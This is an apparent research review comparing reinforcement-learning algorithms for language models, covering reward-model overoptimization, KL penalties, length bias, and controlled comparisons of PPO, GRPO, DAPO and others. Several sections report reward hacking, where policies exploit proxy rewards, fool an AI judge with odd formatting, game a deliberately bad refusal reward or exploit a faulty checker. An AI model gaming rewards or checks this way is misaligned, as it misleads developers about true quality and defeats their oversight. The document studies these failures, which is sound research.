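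The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. This is overoptimization. The team described the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL distance between the trained policy and its starting point. They tested two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, with no change to the weights. The other was RL with PPO. The formulas that fitted were

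$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off, and each method has its own values for both. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

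In this experiment, the quality of the reward model largely determined how far the policy could be optimized before its true quality declined. Larger proxy reward models lowered β, so the policy could move further. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The policy's size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL distance.

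RL and best-of-n are harder to compare. At a given KL distance, RL produced less improvement and less overoptimization than best-of-n. At a given proxy score, the two looked similar, although RL eventually reached a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL distance is a poor way to compare methods, because a policy can move far in directions unrelated to the reward. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) similarly concludes from a formal analysis that distance can limit how far a score departs from true quality but can't be used to rank methods by their vulnerability.

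The experiment used only one RL algorithm, PPO, mostly with default settings, so the formulas don't show whether another algorithm would have done better. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judges, so the experiment can't reveal errors the judges would make themselves, such as preferring an answer that merely looks right.

### DPO overoptimizes without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. With a loose constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

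Gao's RL formula fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the form of his best-of-n formula. The fit confirms the rise and fall but doesn't show that DPO behaves more like RL than like best-of-n. A likely cause of the fall is the weakness described earlier, that DPO's loss can shift probability towards answers nobody has compared.

The loss function affected how much the models overoptimized. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of always pushing them further apart, stayed closer to the starting policy and overoptimized less. The largest model declined little or not at all with IPO, but the smallest declined almost immediately under all three losses, so model size mattered at least as much as the loss function. Correcting for the length of the summaries didn't eliminate overoptimization, which suggests that the models were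 exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

### Comparing algorithms on the same reward

Tang and colleagues compared training on fresh answers with training on fixed ones and found that performance rose and then fell with both. Fresh answers did better at equal KL distance, though that comparison is open to Gao's objection about KL. They also reached a higher peak, which doesn't depend on how distance is measured.

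*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a method that learns the value of each possible next token. It varies the KL penalty to measure how much reward each method gains at a given distance from the starting model. The two methods gained nearly the same reward at each distance on both summaries and dialogue, so they were about equally efficient. However, the reward came from a reward model of the kind used in training, so the methods could still differ in the true quality of their outputs.

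Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested reward hacking more directly in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images and to refuse risky requests. To stress-test the models with up to 8 billion parameters, they used a deliberately bad reward that gave 5 points for one fixed refusal and took away 1 point for anything else. A much larger model then judged which answers were reward hacking.

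| Algorithm | Answers judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across model sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across model sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion parameters, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable, arguing that dividing by the group's standard deviation reduces the effect of extreme rewards. In a group of eight answers with one rewarded refusal, RLOO gives that refusal an advantage of +6.0, while GRPO gives it +2.65.

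That explanation also points to a problem with the comparison, which is that the table doesn't compare the algorithms at equal reward. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO's reward rose fastest and GRPO's most slowly, so GRPO may have been approaching the same result more slowly. A model that learns a bad reward slowly might also learn a good one slowly. Adam cancels much of a constant difference in step size, so speed may not explain the whole gap, but only a comparison at matched reward could show how much of it remains.

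Changing the reward had a large effect in the same project. With a less extreme reward that still favoured refusals, 42.6% of the smallest model's answers were reward hacking. Checking answers for keywords from a reference answer cut this to 25.5%. Adding a second keyword check, meant to confirm that the model had used the image, raised it to 27.7%, because a model could mention the right objects without using the image. The 17-point drop from the first change is about as large as the gap between GRPO and RLOO, but the two come from different tests and can't be ranked.

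No one appears to have run a controlled comparison of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and DPO that uses the same imperfect reward, tunes each method with equal care and measures true quality at equal proxy reward. Such a comparison also appears to be missing for GSPO, CISPO and score centering, which researchers have compared mainly on stability and test scores. Those measures don't show whether a method makes a model more honest or less prone to reward hacking.

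### What the KL penalty protects against

The KL penalty is the part of the algorithm meant to limit overoptimization. In Gao's experiment, it let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy, but the gold score at that distance stayed the same. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the run early. The team warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

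In other experiments, the penalty had a large effect. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a PPO policy trained on an ordinary reward model won 40.2% of comparisons with the penalty and 7.2% without it. The policy's KL distance was 9 with the penalty and 193 without it. After the researchers retrained the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, PPO no longer needed the penalty, so a better reward model could replace a safeguard in the algorithm.

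In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, varying both the reward and the regularization. One reward checked the answer with a fixed rule, and the other came from a small language model that was given the correct answer and graded the response. Every run used REINFORCE with a group average as the baseline. One version added a KL penalty. Another penalized large gradients, which steers training towards policies whose reward hardly changes when the weights change slightly. The table shows percent accuracy on the test problems.

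| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

For the larger model, the gradient penalty added 2.8 points when a rule checked the answers and 65.9 points when the AI judge did. Without regularization, the policy learned odd formatting that misled the judge, and its accuracy collapsed. Seen the other way, replacing the judge with the rule added 71 points without regularization but only 8 with the gradient penalty. The cause lay in both the reward and the algorithm, so the credit for fixing it depends on which one a developer changes first. (The results for the larger model come from single training runs.)

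The table also helps explain why many developers drop the KL penalty for math. With a reliable rule, the penalty brought no improvement, and it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points.

The same team found evidence that regularization can do more than early stopping. On general instructions, they stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, and the KL penalty still raised the final win rate by 4 to 9 points. They also tried periodically replacing the penalty's reference model with the current policy. In theory, i rounds of this have the same best policy as one round with the penalty divided by i, because each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the penalty's strength. In practice, no fixed penalty matched the resets on a summarization task with a gold reward model. A 1-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 78.1%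 with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. The policy's path through training therefore affected its true quality, though the resets also needed many more updates.

A KL penalty can also preserve bad behaviour that the starting model already has. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made the model less likely to exploit a faulty checker. Adding a strong KL penalty removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

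### Lost capabilities and pretraining gradients

Human preferences cover only some of what a model can do, so a policy can earn a high reward while getting worse at other things. For example, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers, but PPO lowered its scores on several standard tests, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax".

Their remedy changed the loss. While PPO increased the reward, a second term trained the model to keep predicting ordinary pretraining text:

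$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here J_PPO is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, and D_pretrain is the text used to train GPT-3. The team set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every rollout, which doubled the training time. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

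| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, everyday reasoning | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The extra term recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation, and it barely changed the contractors' preferences. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a KL penalty 100 times the usual strength failed to restore the scores, and it lowered the reward substantially. Staying close to the original model on customers' prompts evidently did not preserve skills that those prompts rarely used. Adding a term to the loss function is a change of algorithm in the narrow sense, but this term works by bringing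 in data.

Adding pretraining text to PPO helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, SFT 15.8, PPO 13.1 and PPO with pretraining text 15.2. Most of the decline from GPT-3's score seems to have come from SFT, not RL, although the SFT model in the comparison had trained for longer than the one PPO started from.

The extra term also reduced truthfulness on TruthfulQA, which the preference results don't show. The smallest model gave true answers 54.6% of the time after PPO alone but 29.7% with pretraining text added, slightly below the original GPT-3. The largest model's score fell less, from 75.5% to 71.2%. Training on internet text again may restore some of a model's misconceptions along with its skills.

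### Long wrong answers

GRPO's length normalization is a clearer case of an algorithm favouring unintended behaviour. It penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains part of the growth in answer length that many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Under Dr. GRPO, answer length grew less, and wrong answers on five math tests were substantially shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. The reward was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference. But Dr. GRPO removes both length normalization and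 division by the standard deviation, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of length normalization.

Other evidence supports the explanation but suggests that the effect is modest early in training. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer answers when it used wrong answers as well as correct ones, as the explanation predicts. In *R²PO* (2026), the average length of wrong answers on 100 GSM8K problems grew from 281 tokens to 295 over 100 steps of GRPO, while correct answers stayed at 212. Most of the length gap therefore existed before RL, perhaps because harder problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

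Nobody has published a run of R1-Zero's size with the normalization removed, so we don't know how much of its growth in answer length came from this bias. Answers also lengthened in smaller projects that used PPO, but that doesn't rule out the bias as a cause, because Liu and colleagues checked five popular PPO programs and found that all of them divided by answer length too.

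## Do newer algorithms beat PPO and GRPO in controlled tests?

Most papers on a new algorithm report that it beats GRPO, often by a wide margin. When researchers compare several methods using the same model, data and software, the margins usually shrink to a few points, and the methods' ranking changes with the model, task and batch size. The largest gaps come from comparisons where one run seems to have gone wrong.

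### DAPO's 20-point gain

DAPO makes a good first case because Yu and colleagues reported what each of its parts added. They ran RL on the base model Qwen2.5-32B and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each question. Starting from plain GRPO, they added one change on top of another:

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | Step | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | | |
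| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 | Recipe |
| + higher clipping limit | 38 | +2 | Algorithm |
| + gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41 | +3 | Recipe |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 | +1 | Algorithm |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 | Recipe |

The two changes to the update rule accounted for 3 of the 20 points. The other 17 came from choosing which answers and problems enter the update, and from penalizing length. Dynamic sampling was added last, so its 8 points include any benefit from combining it with the four earlier changes. Gains of one or two points could also be due to chance differences between training runs.

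The 30% baseline was probably weak, too, since DeepSeek had already reached 47% with RL on the same base model. DAPO beat that score by 3 points, in half as many training steps.

### Taking GRPO apart

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested changes of this kind separately in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*. They trained base and already post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on three sets of 5,000 math problems, from easy to hard. They then evaluated the models on six math benchmarks.

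Whether a change helped depended on the starting model and the limit on answer length. Weighting every token equally improved the 8-billion-parameter base model, while the post-trained version did better with GRPO's averaging over each answer. The higher clipping limit helped the post-trained models, but the base models gained nothing from it or got worse. Clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in the base models, so a new limit could change little. Ignoring overlong answers helped when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens and made little difference at 20,000.

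The team then combined the two changes that had worked best on base models and called the result Lite PPO. It uses PPO's clipped loss without a critic. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and every token counts equally. Lite PPO did better than GRPO and DAPO on the base models. On the smaller one, GRPO and DAPO collapsed soon after peaking.

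Despite its name, Lite PPO is a form of GRPO, since it compares each answer with the others in its group. It then divides by one number for the whole batch, which leaves the relative weight of different problems unchanged. Its advantages are the same as Dr. GRPO's apart from that common factor, and both methods give tokens in long and short answers the same weight. The result is best read as support for Dr. GRPO's two corrections, which this team reached by a different route. The size of the improvement is less clear, because Liu, Liu and colleagues published smoothed learning curves instead of final scores, and their configuration lists a single seed.

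In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed parts of GRPO to see which were necessary. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, generating eight answers of up to 512 tokens for each problem. To save memory they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format another 0.1. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five English math tests.

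| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO without the importance ratio and clip | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO with positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| No ratio, clip or group baseline | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |
| Imitating the best answer in each group | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |

(For the untrained Llama model, 17.2 is the average of the five published scores. The paper's own table gives 13.4.)

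Removing the ratio and the clip did no harm, but the average gains of 0.1 to 1.0 points are too small to show that it helped. One of the five tests has only 40 problems, so a single extra correct answer there raises the average by half a point. On two Chinese math tests, the simplified version scored nearly 4 points higher with the Qwen models and 3.5 points lower with Llama.

Removing the baseline as well, however, lowered scores by 1 to 7 points, and ignoring negative advantages left the smallest model worse than before training. Both changes stop training from directly pushing down the probability of wrong answers, since without a baseline a wrong answer earns 0 or 0.1 rather than a negative value. GRPO without the ratio and the clip is REINFORCE with a group baseline and a KL penalty, and that was enough for these models. Clipping may still be useful in longer runs, or where developers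 make many updates from each batch.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and then tested them on general reasoning benchmarks. All three algorithms improved on the starting model. DAPO did best overall, but only with dynamic sampling turned off. Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain in DAPO's own ablation, so its value seems to depend on the task. Larger groups helped both GRPO and DAPO.

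### Does the loss function matter by only one point?

Li ran the widest comparison, with roughly 240 training runs, and found that the rankings of algorithms changed with model size. All the runs trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K problems. Li concludes that model size makes a difference of about 50 points, the training paradigm about 10, learning from fresh answers instead of fixed ones about 9, and the loss function about 1. Li's own data do not support the last figure well, which matters because designing new losses would be close to pointless if it held generally.

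The estimate seems to come from three preference losses: DPO, IPO and KTO (which learns from single answers labelled good or bad). At 1.5 billion parameters, their GSM8K scores were initially within 1.2 points of one another. But a software bug had given every run the same order of training data, regardless of its seed. When Li fixed the bug and retrained each method with three seeds, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 3.2 points.

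The RL losses differed far more. At the same model size, the untrained model scored 31.2%, GRPO 58.0%, GSPO 39.6% and CISPO 5.2%. These scores are weak evidence of how good GSPO and CISPO are, because both come from the first of three passes through the data. The CISPO run also clearly broke down, with 73–85% of its ratios clipped and a KL distance that the software could no longer compute. Li describes CISPO as a sentence-level method, whereas MiniMax designed it to work on single tokens, so the software may not have run MiniMax's algorithm. The failed run doesn't show that a good loss adds 50 points, but leaving it out would make the choice of loss look safer than it was.

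Every method also used the same learning rate of one millionth, which may not have suited all the losses equally well. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Li used LoRA, which usually needs a higher learning rate than training all the weights. SFT raised that model's score by only 0.6 points, so the model may have barely changed during training.

In a separate experiment, Li trained DPO and 19 alternatives to it with five seeds each. None of the alternatives did significantly better than DPO's 49.8%, and one, SimPO, did significantly worse at 38.2%. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, but its 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant. Li set a strict threshold for significance because, among 19 alternatives, one is likely to look better by luck.

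With five runs per loss, the test could reliably detect only a large advantage. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and an alternative with the same spread would need a true advantage of roughly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing. Li puts the required advantage at 1 point, which is hard to reconcile with ORPO's result. The same bug may have affected this experiment, since 12 of the 20 losses ended all five runs with identical values. The experiment makes a very large improvement over DPO unlikely, but it can't rule out one of 3 or 4 points.

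The algorithms differed far more on GSM8K than on harder problems. Leaving out CISPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter models' GSM8K scores ranged over 19.3 points, from 38.7% with SimPO to 58.0% with GRPO. On the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, five of the same methods scored within 0.54 points of each other, less than the standard error of a single score. Li concludes that the algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. A simpler explanation is that the models practised only on grade-school problems, so no algorithm improved their skill at harder ones and there were no gains to compare. Training changed almost nothing on three tests of general reasoning, where the untrained model averaged 59.3% and the trained ones between 59.0% and 59.5%. Comparing the algorithms on MATH would require training on problems of that kind.

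The effect of model size, the largest in the ranking, is confounded with answer format. Li's main results use strict scoring, which accepts a correct number only in the expected format. Li also scored answers with a flexible method that looks for the number anywhere in the answer.

| Model | Training | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B | SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
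| 3B | DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B | SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B | SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B | IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B | KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B | SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Before SFT or DPO, the 3-billion-parameter model solved most of the problems but usually gave its answer in the wrong format. SFT and DPO raised its score by 6 or 7 points under strict scoring but lowered it by about 20 points under flexible scoring. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters with SFT added 58 points under strict scoring and 36 under flexible scoring.

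The study's most striking reversal also depends on the scoring. SimPO, the weakest preference method on the small models, ranks first at 7 billion parameters under strict scoring but fourth of five under flexible scoring. SFT still falls from first of these five methods at 1.5 billion parameters to last at 7 billion under either measure.

Li's data suggest, more narrowly, that training on fresh answers, as GRPO does, may help at some model sizes. GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds for each. At 0.5 billion parameters, it scored 1.5 points lower than DPO, perhaps because such a small model rarely produces a correct answer to learn from.

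### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

The clearest comparison of PPO with GRPO comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. Both methods used the same loss, which discards tokens with extreme importance ratios. The main difference was that PPO estimated the advantage with a critic, while GRPO used the group's average and standard deviation. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the critic but not of PPO's clip.

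The team varied the batch size (the number of rollouts per update) and how much PPO relied on its critic. They did the latter by changing λ, which they adjusted to the length of each rollout. At the first token of a long answer, the actual score's weight was almost zero in the version that relied on the critic most, 14% in the middle version and 51% in the version that relied on it least.

For math, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems, with three seeds per setting and 800 updates per run. The table shows average percent accuracy on five tests. The model scored 20.0 before this training.

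| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, medium | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

With four rollouts per update, the best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 points. With 1,024, GRPO matched the two PPO versions that relied less on the critic and beat the one that relied on it most. GRPO did worse with tiny batches partly because it gets no training signal from a problem when all the answers are right or all are wrong. Each batch of four had two answers to each of two problems. The two answers to a problem were both right or both wrong at least half the time, so at least a quarter of the batches produced no update signal.

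The differences between algorithms are small compared with the other differences in the table. Even with the smallest batch, which used only 3,200 rollouts, GRPO scored 20 points higher than the untrained model. So few examples probably taught the base model mostly how to present its answers. Increasing the batch to 4,096 added another 8 points but took about a thousand times as many rollouts. Switching to the best PPO version never added more than 2.7 points.

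For longer tasks, the team trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that runs commands in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per attempt. Hidden tests checked the final state of the machine. The scores are averages over two benchmarks, and the model scored 18.0% before this training.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, medium reliance | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
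| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO's lead was larger here, up to 5.9 points, and GRPO needed a batch of 2,048 to close it. However, each cell had only one training run. Each score comes from eight rounds of testing, which reduces the noise from testing but not the effect of luck in training.

The benefit of the critic depends even more on batch size when measured in computing time. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342, a saving of 3.8 times. This excludes the roughly 50 GPU-hours spent pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. For a developer who trained only one model, all of those hours would count, and the saving would drop to about 2.4 times. At a batch of 2,048, the critic was a net loss, since GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing time.

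### Why the critic's advantage fades

A good critic removes much of the sampling noise from an update, but where PPO uses the critic's predictions in place of the real score, errors in those predictions slightly bias the average update. A larger batch reduces the noise but not this bias.

Wei and colleagues put this into a formula. They measure an update by the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of the true policy gradient, which is 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are unrelated. For a batch of B rollouts, the expected cosine is approximately

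$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here c is the cosine the method would reach with an unlimited batch, so bias lowers it, and ν measures the noise. As an invented example, suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000, while PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500. With a batch of 128, PPO's updates have a cosine of 0.36 and GRPO's have 0.25. With a batch of 8,192, PPO reaches 0.78 and GRPO 0.90. The two are equal at a batch of about 2,170.

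Relying less on the critic raises c and adds some noise. If PPO had c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000, GRPO would not catch up until the batch size reached about 8,300, and by then both methods would be close to their limits. This matches the math results, where GRPO overtook only the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. It also fits RLHF experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, in which PPO earned less reward the more it relied on the critic's forecasts.

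Testing the formula requires knowing the true gradient, which takes too much computation to measure precisely for a language model. The team instead measured it on two simulated control tasks, using about two million rollouts per estimate. Pendulum requires swinging up a pole and balancing it, and HalfCheetah requires making a jointed figure run. The formula's predictions closely matched the measured cosines. In HalfCheetah, PPO's average update was always less accurate than GRPO's, but PPO had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons.

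These tasks also show why a critic helps more on longer tasks. When a single reward arrives at the end, more actions share it, and each of them adds noise to the gradient. GRPO's gradient noise in HalfCheetah rose from 144 to 4,032 as the team lengthened the task from 5 actions to 200. In Pendulum, GRPO needed a batch of at least 4 to beat the PPO version that relied most on its critic when the task lasted 5 actions, 256 when it lasted 25, and 65,536 when it lasted 200. In the longest version of HalfCheetah, the two PPO versions that relied less on their critics still beat GRPO at a batch of 65,536. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in classical control tasks, where methods without a critic did worse than PPO except on short tasks.

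The explanation is plausible for language models, but the evidence for it is less direct. The control policies were tiny networks, and the math and terminal tasks differed in much more than length. Wei and colleagues also kept the policy's learning rate at one millionth for every batch size, although larger batches usually allow larger steps. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) raised the rate with the square root of the batch size in its PPO experiments, which would mean a 32-fold increase between batch sizes of 4 and 4,096. Tuning the rate for each batch size could change the point at which GRPO catches up. The runs also had a fixed number of updates, so we can't tell from them which method would level off at a higher score.

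Even so, the study explains how careful teams can reach opposite conclusions about PPO. Wei and colleagues point out that two recent methods with critics, VAPO and SAO, had good reported results against GRPO with batches of 512 and 128. Those sizes fall in the range where a critic still helped the terminal agents. A laboratory that trains with several thousand rollouts per update might see no benefit from these methods.

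### A wide gap between GRPO and REINFORCE++

The choice of algorithm mattered much more in one comparison of agents. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and with REINFORCE++, which adds PPO's clip and a KL penalty to REINFORCE and, like GRPO, has no critic. The tasks were a text-based crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated grid world (BabyAI) and answering questions with a search engine. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

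| Model | Training | TextCraft | BabyAI | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 14.0 | 52.2 | 13.5 |
| 3B | REINFORCE++ | 28.0 | 70.0 | 13.3 |
| 3B | GRPO | 75.0 | 93.3 | 25.8 |
| 7B | None | 42.0 | 66.7 | 18.8 |
| 7B | REINFORCE++ | 73.0 | 84.4 | 24.0 |
| 7B | GRPO | 83.0 | 92.2 | 34.0 |

The smaller model trained with GRPO scored higher on all three tests than the larger one trained with REINFORCE++. Xi and colleagues conclude that GRPO has a fundamental advantage that matters more than model size. But its leads on TextCraft (2 tasks out of 100) and search (7 questions out of 400) are too small to count as evidence, and only its lead on BabyAI (8 tasks out of 90) is close to statistically significant.

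The gap between the two algorithms on the 3-billion-parameter model is too large to be chance in the test, but the REINFORCE++ run looks faulty. On search, the model did no better after REINFORCE++ training than before. A working RL method should have improved it, so the settings probably didn't suit REINFORCE++, and the paper's main text mentions no separate tuning for it. The 7-billion-parameter GRPO model also scores 83.0% on TextCraft in this comparison but 89.0% in the paper's main results, and the difference is unexplained.

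REINFORCE++ did learn with the larger model, but GRPO still led by 8 to 10 points on every task. Xi and colleagues mistakenly attribute this lead to GRPO comparing actions with a "learned baseline", while REINFORCE++ relies on the noisy final scores of whole attempts. GRPO also uses the final scores of whole attempts, and it compares them with the average for the same task, which is not learned. In Scale AI's language-model experiments, the critic never raised the average score by more than 5.9 points.

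The more likely cause is that REINFORCE++ compares each attempt's reward with the average for the whole batch, which is a poor comparison when tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, as they do in TextCraft. If this is right, most of GRPO's advantage here comes from its baseline, which RLOO shares. The same team could have tested this with RLOO, which the AgentGym-RL software includes, but they left it out of their comparison.

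## Do better algorithms raise the ceiling or reach it sooner?

A comparison that stops after a fixed number of updates can't show whether the leading method will reach a higher final score or is only improving faster towards a score that its rival will also reach. The difference matters more as laboratories spend more on RL, because extra compute makes up for slow improvement but doesn't raise the score at which a method levels off.

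*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment built around this distinction. The researchers, working mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems, and the longest took 100,000 GPU-hours.

### Fitting a curve to a training run

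The team held 1,000 problems out of the training set. Every 100 updates, the model answered each of them 16 times, and the team fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the average score:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R(C) is the score after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling, the asymptote that the score approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. B and C_mid describe compute efficiency.

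Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours (both numbers are invented). The table shows the effect of changing B or A.

| A | B | Score at 8,000 GPU-hours | Score at 32,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 1.77 | 0.585 | 0.608 |
| 0.61 | 2.01 | 0.592 | 0.609 |
| 0.52 | 2.01 | 0.507 | 0.519 |

Raising B from 1.77 to 2.01 adds 0.7 points at 8,000 GPU-hours and almost nothing at 32,000. The run with the lower B needs about 9,700 GPU-hours to match what the other achieves in 8,000, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2. Raising the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61 adds 8.5 points at 8,000 GPU-hours, and the lead keeps growing with more compute. The run with the lower ceiling cannot reach 0.592 however much compute it uses.

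Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law instead. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of their longest run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the score was levelling off near 0.65. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 from the same data, and the second half of the run followed it closely. They left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because scores rise quickly and irregularly during roughly the first pass through the training data.

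Short runs leave much more room for error, because a ceiling can't be estimated with confidence until the curve visibly bends towards it. The curve in the second row of the table has a ceiling of 0.61. Between 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours, it stays within 0.007 of a curve with a ceiling of 0.70, a B of 1.53 and a C_mid of 2,800, and ordinary training noise could hide a gap that small. By 16,000 GPU-hours the two curves are 0.07 apart.

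### Adding changes and taking them away

The team began with a baseline close to GRPO, without a KL penalty and with DAPO's higher clipping limit. They tested changes to it in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and trained for longer when a change proved stable. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then put the old choices back one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

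| Component | Kind of change | Added to the baseline | Removed from the finished recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISPO's loss instead of DAPO's | Algorithm | Much higher asymptote (GSPO's loss did nearly as well) | Similar asymptote; B falls from 2.01 to 1.77 |
| 32-bit precision at the output layer | Recipe | Asymptote rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
| Leaving out problems whose answers all score the same | Recipe | Higher asymptote | Similar asymptote |
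| Averaging the loss over each problem's tokens | Algorithm | Highest asymptote of three options | Similar asymptote |
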